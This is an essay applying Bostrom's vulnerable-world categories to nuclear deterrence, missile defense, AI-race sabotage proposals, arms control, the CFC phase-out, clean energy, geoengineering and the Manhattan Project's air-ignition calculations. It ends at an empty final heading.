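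In the 1970s the Soviet Union built submarines whose longer-range missiles let them stay in guarded waters near home, where the water was too shallow for sound to carry as far. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays, and reportedly with taps on Soviet undersea communication cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said of the Soviet submarines that the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

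Jeremiah was recalling secret operations, so outsiders can't check his claim. He said only that the Navy could do something "quite serious" to the Soviet submarines, which is less than destroying them all. If ten submarines are at sea and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of tracking each one at a given moment, the chance of tracking all ten is only 35 percent.

Missiles carried on trucks were a newer problem. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent program that aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of mobile missiles. Each missile truck traveled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the convoy's radio messages could gradually reveal its routes and launch sites. Most of the program's results are still secret, but even if it met its goal, a quarter of the missiles could have survived.

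Skeptics point to the 1991 Gulf War, when aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed success. Long and Green reply that nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand and that the Scud crews avoided radio. A nuclear warhead also doesn't need to land as close to a launcher as an ordinary bomb does.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

Bostrom suggests that if submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes a "transparent ocean" among the superweapons that AI might make possible.

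Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. The only application that helped was using AI to pick out submarine noises from underwater recordings, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Physics explains much of why missile submarines are hard to find. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. They are also so quiet that submarines sometimes collide because neither crew hears the other. If each sensor could detect a submarine 10 kilometers away, covering 30 million square kilometers would take about 95,000 sensors. If each raised one false alarm a month, there would be more than 3,000 to investigate each day.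 A submarine quiet enough to halve the detection range would require four times as many sensors.

Better software can't remove the trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms. A navy hiding its submarines can also add noise, jam sensors and send out decoys. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that detection will improve a great deal, but that submarines will get quieter engines, new hull materials and decoy drones in response.

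Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones, so both countries keep them in guarded waters close to home. Stefanick thinks new sensors and underwater drones will help the defenders more than the hunters, because this equipment is much easier to install and maintain near one's own coast. The number of American attack submarines, which would do the hunting, also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

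Lieber and Press reply that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War. But Ludvik notes that they rely on these old cases because current capabilities are secret. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American submarines. Lieber and Press's detailed study of mobile missiles concerns North Korea, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

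The stronger worry is that AI will speed up research in general. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could put retaliation in doubt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that governments are very slow to modify strategic weapons. A missile submarine serves for about 40 years, so a rival with faster research might find a weakness long before the navy could replace it. Still, according to the paper, the United States could probably always keep some way to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race.

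For now, the evidence suggests that the large nuclear powers' retaliatory forces are fairly safe and that small ones are much less safe. Small forces have always been vulnerable, but Ludvik observes that great powers have considered destroying them and have never done it, partly because of alliances, norms and the target's conventional forces.

A government may also react to a threat that does not yet exist. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy warned that AI could lead to arms races and riskier postures even if deterrence holds. A frightened government could let junior commanders launch missiles, or hand the decision to a machine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand", which partly automated retaliation, as a precedent and suggests that automation might appeal to states that are falling behind.

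### How a shield can help an attacker

Missile defense may not be purely protective, even though an interceptor can't destroy a city. Suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads and A builds a shield that can stop 100.

| What happens | Warheads B launches | Reach A without a shield | Reach A with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| B strikes first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's warheads | 100 | 100 | 0 |

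The shield would barely help A if B attacked first, but it would let A attack B and escape retaliation. B would have good reason to fear the shield even if A built it only to save lives. In a crisis, B might fire first, while it still had all 1,000 warheads.

If both countries had perfect shields, neither could destroy the other. The danger comes before shields are perfect, when one can stop retaliation weakened by a first strike but not a full attack. The danger also depends on what the shield protects, because interceptors make retaliation less certain when they guard cities but more certain when they guard only missile silos.

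The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a way of safeguarding mutual vulnerability. The treaty let each country defend two sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota until it closed the site in 1976.

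In 1983 President Reagan proposed a much larger defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He offered to share the technology, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe him. At Reykjavik in 1986, the two discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the defense program to laboratories and Reagan refused. The proposed defense thus helped prevent an agreement to disarm, although nobody knows whether the two governments would have carried it out.

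Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze proposed two requirements for any such system. It had to survive an attack, and adding more defense had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. Defenses in space do badly on cost because satellites keep moving. If an orbiting interceptor can reach a rising missile up to 800 kilometers away before the missile's engines burn out, it covers about 2 million of Earth's 510 million square kilometers, so only about one interceptor in 250 would be in range of a given launch site at any moment. Assigning two interceptors to each missile would require about 500 in orbit for every missile the enemy could launch at once from that area. If a missile cost $100 million, the defense would be cheaper only if each interceptor cost less than $200,000, including launch.

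Ground-based defenses avoid this problem, but they usually have to hit warheads in space, where a light balloon travels as fast as a warhead and can serve as a decoy.

### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, mainly to defend itself against countries such as North Korea. It now has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. President Trump wants a far larger system called Golden Dome. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), its most contentious part is a constellation of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. Scoles writes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the constellation does not yet exist, though companies are competing to build it.

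The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). The two figures may describe different systems, because the program's staff did not brief the budget office until four months after the office published its estimate. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that interceptors account for most of the cost, so cheaper rockets would reduce it only a little.

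By early October 2026, Congress had not passed the measure meant to fund Golden Dome in 2027. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the program's head warned it would probably end without the extra money. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego reject the whole idea in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a missile defense with narrower aims than a complete shield. Protecting against decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders so that nobody can order retaliation, would strengthen deterrence. Stopping a single missile launched by accident or by a reckless government would also be valuable. But Russia and China can't be sure that the system will stay limited, and the same interceptors could shoot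 down the missiles they had left after an American attack.

A missile defense can provoke a response even if it would never work, because rivals plan for the possibility that it will. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons designed to evade missile defenses, and said they were a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

This makes missile defense the hardest case for Buterin's program. A technology can be entirely defensive and still make war more likely, so its builders need to ask how much it would help a country that attacked first, as well as whether it protects people. Hardened silos and food reserves spread around the country would help an attacker less than a missile shield over its cities, although food reserves could make a government slightly more willing to risk war.

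### Attacks that are hard to answer

An engineered virus could be even harder to trace than a bomb in a shipping container. The victim might not know for months whether the outbreak was deliberate, let alone who caused it. If an attacker has an even chance of staying anonymous, a threat of 100 units of damage in retaliation deters the attacker no better than a threat of 50 units that was certain to be carried out.

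A government could secretly vaccinate its own people before releasing a virus, and the vaccine would play the same role as country A's shield. This would be risky because the virus could mutate and vaccinating millions would be hard to hide. Governments can reduce the danger by sharing vaccines openly and favoring defenses that work against any germ, such as air filters.

Small drones can attack retaliatory weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks, destroying bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine took credit, but another attacker might not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that autonomous weapons could also destroy command centers very quickly. Drones could not easily reach a submarine on patrol, so countries that rely on bombers or a few truck-mounted missiles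 are the most vulnerable.

A decisive lead in AI could leave rivals unable to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first country to control human-level AI would dominate its rivals in every field. Waiting would then offer no safety, because the country that waited would have no second strike. This assumption is very strong, since a country with nuclear submarines could still threaten the leader unless the leader's AI found a way to disable or intercept their missiles.

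### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a substitute called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI, its rivals would disable the project before it finished. They could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training, openly attack the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because data centers are easy to sabotage and very hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

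The proposal is for governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing in advance on which actions count as escalation, putting large data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. AI systems might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing its secrets.

This differs from nuclear deterrence because rivals have to respond before the disaster. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but governments could easily disagree about when an AI project becomes too dangerous. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of noticing such a project in time and an 80 percent chance of stopping it once they notice, the project still succeeds 36 percent of the time.

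*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war under this arrangement as high. The arrangement would be stable only while countries could see and sabotage one another's projects, which is easier when training requires many thousands of chips. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. The paper favors an internationally agreed way to halt AI development, and describes mutual sabotage as at best a step toward one.

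### Could global governance disarm states?

Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities is an authority strong enough to stop every state from using the dangerous technology. For example, it could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and carry out any necessary inspections. It might keep some weapons itself in case a country secretly rebuilt its own. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once such an authority exists, but creating one is difficult.

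The United States proposed something similar in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would then have given up its bombs. Neither side trusted the other enough to take the first step. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not give up its veto over punishments for violations.

Arms control has since achieved a lot without such an authority. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, over 80 percent fewer than in 1986. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that countries had destroyed all their declared stocks of chemical weapons. But chemical weapons had limited military value, so governments gave up little by destroying them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological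 weapons program.

Nuclear agreements have also been breaking down. The treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

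Deep cuts also become harder as the numbers fall. Hiding 20 warheads hardly matters if each country has 1,500, but if everyone else has none, those 20 give their owner a monopoly. Lieber and Press, like Schelling, warn that cuts can make a first strike easier, and add that conventional missiles, sensors and defenses keep improving. A safer agreement would limit those other systems too, but it would be harder to negotiate and verify.

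Bostrom doubts that governments could create a strong authority after a new danger appeared, because international agreements can take decades. He would rather build ways of settling disputes while relations are fairly peaceful. He also sees some promise in making governments less hostile, since a Type-2a vulnerability may involve only two or three states. The option of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that get along as well as Finland and Sweden do.

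Preventive policing would do little to help, because the people preparing the attack would be the ones running the police. It could even make war more likely by helping a government silence its opponents. Bostrom notes that surveillance might make arms agreements easier to verify, but that would require governments to share what they learned. A government that wanted to cheat could use the same system to catch anyone who tried to warn foreign inspectors.

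## What answers slow harms that millions of people each add to?

In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage adds up from many small acts. Nobody decides on destruction, as someone must for a first strike or an engineered plague. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a climate so sensitive that people would face 15 or 20°C of warming by 2100 instead of about 3°C.

He suggests other changes that would make the problem harder. Fossil fuels could be more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive and difficult to develop. Greenhouse gases could build up for a long time without noticeable harm before temperatures suddenly shot up. He adds that the threat might be serious enough only if geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, did not work.

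A planet that sensitive would probably never have produced a civilization. In the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, the air held nearly ten times as much carbon dioxide as today, and on such a planet the heat would have disrupted the evolution of complex life. Bostrom therefore offers a more realistic version with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs hardly occur in nature and are very powerful greenhouse gases. If industry had needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate had been large but delayed, people could have done enormous damage before they noticed.

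### How small a reward is enough

Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. Few people would bother if it saved them nothing, but he thinks saving less than 1 percent of income may be enough to tempt half the world, judging by how little most people give to global charity.

People can each gain from an act that leaves everyone worse off when many do it. Suppose that 8 billion people each earn $10,000 a year, and that a harmful act saves each person who does it 1 percent of their income, or $100 a year. If 4 billion people do it, everyone's income halves for ten years. The world loses $400 trillion, or $100,000 for each person who took part. But that loss is spread over everyone, so each participant's own act costs them only about a thousandth of a cent.

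Charitable giving may be a poor guide to how much income it would take to tempt people into causing harm, since Bostrom concedes that they might give up more to avoid causing harm than to help strangers. Still, a large increase in altruism would achieve little. If it took a gain of 2 percent of income to tempt half of humanity instead of 1 percent, only acts worth between 1 and 2 percent would become safe. If the gain from a harmful act could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent of income, with each tenfold range equally likely, those acts would make up just 10 percent of cases.

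Altruism could do more through politics. Someone who wouldn't give up $100 a year alone might vote for a law that made everyone do it. In the example, even a selfish voter should support such a law, because it costs $100 a year and prevents a loss of $50,000.

### When the harmless option is cheaper

Technology can reduce harms that millions of people each add to by making a harmless substitute cheaper than the harmful act. Selfish people will then switch without any police, treaty or appeal to conscience. This kind of protection also has an advantage over vaccines and missile defenses, because nobody is trying to defeat it.

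The substitute has to be cheaper when people choose, though. If a new solar farm can produce electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour and a new coal plant for $70, nobody has a financial reason to build the coal plant. But if an existing coal plant can run for $30, its owner will keep it running. Coal will also probably get cheaper as other customers stop buying it.

In Bostrom's example, the world is safe if slightly less than half of humanity does the harmful thing. With climate change, halving emissions would not be enough, because carbon dioxide accumulates. It would still reach a dangerous concentration, but in roughly twice the time. A substitute therefore has to replace nearly all uses of fossil fuels, even where it is most expensive, such as on long flights.

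### How the world gave up CFCs

CFCs were themselves a safer substitute. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, developed CFCs, which were neither flammable nor very toxic.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects life on the ground from the most harmful ultraviolet rays. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

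Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later changes required them to stop nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries to do so by 2010. Rich countries also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones replace their equipment.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from those countries and, later, could not sell CFCs to them. They also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore became more costly as more countries joined, and eventually every country did.

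The treaty and the substitutes contributed in different ways, depending on the use.

| Use of CFCs | Main substitutes | Cost compared with CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Butane and similar gases, hand pumps | Often lower |
| Cleaning electronics | Water-based cleaning, solder that needs no cleaning | Often lower after a redesign |
| Refrigerators and air conditioners | HCFCs and HFCs, which are related chemicals | Several times higher per kilogram at first |

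Cheaper substitutes could have replaced CFCs in many spray cans without a treaty, although in the United States public worry and a 1978 ban sped up the change. Refrigeration still needed new substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for them in the 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, which the treaty did.

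The substitutes, in turn, made the treaty affordable. If a new refrigerant added $10 to the price of a refrigerator that lasted 15 years, the owner would pay less than a dollar extra a year. A treaty that required people to live without refrigerators would probably have failed.

Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues estimated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

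By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned ozone-depleting substances, according to Meteorological Technology International's *ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because these chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

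The ozone hole also varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons from 1990 to 2010, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). But ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

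The substitutes caused problems of their own. HCFCs also damage ozone, though less than CFCs. HFCs don't damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so countries agreed to reduce them too in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Bartels reports in *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* that President Trump signed the American legislation on HFCs at the request of industry groups. By then, American companies were selling the next generation of substitutes.

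The original treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that the escaping chemicals are also slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

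### Cheap solar power and record emissions

Clean energy has been a partial success. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost more than 40 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 4 cents in 2024. Lithium-ion battery packs became roughly 90 percent cheaper over that period. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total production, so ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90 percent.

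Governments paid for much of the early growth in solar power. Germany, for example, guaranteed high prices for solar electricity before it could compete, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand. Once panels were cheap, they also spread for reasons that had little to do with the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, largely because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable.

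When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries keep their promises, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reports that the agency credits the agreement with a "pivotal" role in the improvement. But solar and wind power have also grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, so it is hard to separate the agreement's effect from that of falling prices.

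Clean energy still isn't growing fast enough to cause a lasting fall in emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting only two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. It projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tons. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) links the dip to the war in Iran, which has reduced oil use.

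Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tons of CO2, a record according to *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026). At that rate, in about three and a half years people will have emitted enough to warm the planet by 1.5°C, the more ambitious Paris goal.

National promises are also too weak. They would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Returning to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 with as little overshoot as possible would require a 45 percent cut, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

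Warming of 2.8°C would do great harm, but few economists expect it to halve world output, so it would probably fall short of Bostrom's threshold. Progress in limiting warming is partly due to luck, since physics happens to allow cheap solar cells. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, clean energy would stay expensive however much governments spent on it.

### Cooling the planet directly

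The best-studied kind of geoengineering would use aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. Volcanoes have shown that such particles can cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released roughly 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide, which formed a haze that lowered the average global temperature by about half a degree for a year or so.

Stratospheric aerosol injection would be a protective technology in Bostrom's sense, because it would reduce the damage from emissions without stopping anyone from emitting. It would also be cheap enough for dozens of governments to afford. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a program to offset half of the new warming would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years.

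The low price is also dangerous because it lets one government act without the consent of the rest. If 20 governments could start such a program and each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so in a given decade, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. A country that blamed the program for a drought might then respond with force, which would turn a Type-2b problem into a conflict between states.

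Bostrom warns researchers against developing forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate. Aircraft programs do not fit that description, because they would need a large fleet and thousands of flights a year, and other countries would notice them. The American startup Make Sunsets has released sulfur dioxide from weather balloons, but at 2 kilograms per balloon, lifting a million tons a year would take 500 million balloons.

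Researchers disagree about the side effects. The particles could change rainfall, including the monsoons that billions of people depend on, and sulfates could slow the recovery of the ozone layer. Supporters think moderate use would do much less harm than the warming it prevented, but hundreds of academics have signed a call for governments to agree never to use the particles. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the latest international assessment of the ozone layer covers the effects of such particles, and the full report is expected at the end of 2026.

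The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If they were masking 1°C of warming and the flights stopped, most of that warming could return within about a decade, roughly four times as fast as the planet is warming now. A short interruption would do little harm, and other countries could keep spare aircraft ready. But a world war or a severe pandemic might stop every program at once and add rapid warming to the original disaster. In Bostrom's scenario, the particles would have to mask 15°C or more, and stopping could itself devastate civilization.

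Public and private funders are already paying for research on cooling the climate. In 2025 the British government's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for such work, including small outdoor experiments. The startup Stardust raised $60 million the same year to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments. Florida, by contrast, made it a felony to release substances into the air to change the weather or the intensity of sunlight.

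### Why governments rarely need to watch individuals

Governments can limit slow harms without the near-perfect policing that a deadly virus would require. If a government misses 1 percent of polluters, it fails to prevent about 1 percent of the damage. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterward. They can also tax coal, oil and gas at the mine, well or port, without tracking individual drivers.

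Air samples and factory inspections were enough to reverse a rise in emissions of CFC-11. In 2018 American scientists reported that these emissions had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making the gas. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers had been using CFC-11 illegally because it was cheap. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

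Bostrom's "runaway mob" scenario illustrates one kind of Type-2b vulnerability that might require close surveillance. The mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, so joining is the safest choice for each person, and every new member makes the mob more dangerous. If it began with 100 people and doubled every day, it would have more than 100,000 members after ten days. The police would have to notice it early, because it would soon outnumber them.

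He suggests that an invention, perhaps a clever cryptocurrency payment system, could help organized crime grow in a similar way. Punishing members afterward would not work if the organization had already become stronger than the state. Its activity would be hidden and its growth rapid, unlike emissions, which are easy to measure and build up slowly.

### Getting states to agree

Even a government that could enforce any environmental law perfectly might not choose to pass one. Suppose a country can prevent $30 billion of damage worldwide by spending $10 billion on cutting emissions. If it would have suffered 2 percent of that damage, it spends $10 billion to save itself $0.6 billion. Every country would be better off if they all made the cuts, but each has a reason to let the others pay.

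The United States has left the Paris Agreement, which cannot force a country to stay or to keep its promises. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming. Every five years of delay at the current level of emissions raises peak warming by about another 0.1°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

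Bostrom's remedy is a global institution that could compel every state to do its part. The Montreal Protocol achieved nearly universal cooperation without one by making it more expensive to stay out than to join. Countries also have less to fear from cheating on such a treaty than from cheating on an arms control agreement, because a country that hides some emissions does not gain a weapon.

Governments have begun to use trade in climate policy too. Since January 2026, European importers of goods such as steel and cement have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emitted in making them. This gives other countries a reason to adopt their own carbon prices. But trade pressure can also work against climate policy. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs and other penalties against countries that supported a global charge on emissions from ships, and governments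 postponed the vote on it.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin also credits past environmental repairs to deliberate, coordinated effort, and argues that the pursuit of profit will not automatically produce the technologies people need. This fits the history of CFCs and solar power, where governments created a market for substitutes before they could compete. His preference for decentralized defense therefore still leaves governments a good deal to do.

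Trade penalties work best when the substitute is nearly as cheap as what it replaces. If giving up fossil fuels costs a country 1 percent of its income, the threat of losing trade worth 3 percent should be enough. In "worse global warming", the cost might be 20 percent, and other countries would struggle to impose a penalty that large without badly hurting themselves. An authority that could compel every state would be most useful in that case, but the countries most dependent on fossil fuels would have the strongest reason to prevent its creation.

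## Could a technology destroy civilization by accident?

In a Type-0 vulnerability, everyone has misjudged how dangerous a technology is, so even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead and use it. People who burn coal or build missiles, by contrast, can find out what harm they might do. No Type-0 vulnerability has yet devastated civilization, but scientists have several times stopped to check whether an experiment might destroy the world, most famously during the development of the atomic bomb.

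### Setting fire to the air

In July 1942, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to decide whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts the tradition that they soon agreed it was and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. In that weapon, the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Edward Teller, one of the group, asked whether the same heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause more, the burning could spread around the world.

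Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross the country by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that they met at Compton's vacation home in Michigan and, as Compton later recalled, concluded that they needed more experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller.

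Emil Konopinski then made more careful calculations at Los Alamos. The surviving account is a secret report, LA-602, that he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Their method had three steps:

1. They estimated how fast fusion would heat the air. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused very readily when they collided and that every fusion released 17.7 million electron volts, about the most that the likely reactions could yield. Both assumptions exaggerated the danger.
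2. They estimated how fast the air would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.
3. They divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools and the burning dies out.

At lower temperatures, the air would lose thousands of times as much energy as it gained from fusion. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Even then, fusion would replace only about 60 percent of the lost energy.

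No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature anyway. The fast particles from each fusion travel about 57 meters before they give up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with at least that radius. Even if all the bomb's energy went into the air, this would require the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of nuclear fuel. The three physicists thought at most 1 percent of the energy would, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that the first bomb fissioned.

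They still saw a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they noted that nobody had measured the key reaction. They wrote that the complexity of their argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The experimenters, who were not told the purpose of the measurements according to Wiescher and Langanke, found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 for the largest bomb ever exploded.

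Bethe (1946) also compared the bomb with stars, noting that an atomic bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, whereas the center of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. The elements in air and water are also common in stars, where they burn over millions or billions of years. If these elements reacted easily at such temperatures, stars would already have used them up. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

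### Where "three in a million" came from

According to many accounts, the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at just under three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the number to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in 1975 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

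Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. LA-602 partly supports him, since it compares rates of energy gain and loss and contains no such probability. Three in a million may have been a limit Compton considered tolerable, or a misunderstanding from the start. The figure has also changed in retelling, and a note to Horgan's interview gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth as high.

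In an interview published by Web of Stories, Teller said that later measurements and calculations had improved the physicists' assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". Neither his figures nor Bethe's "impossible" seems to allow for the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

A few people still had in mind that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire when the United States exploded the first one in the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Enrico Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether it would happen. The flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected, and for a moment he thought the air had caught fire.

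### A calculation that failed

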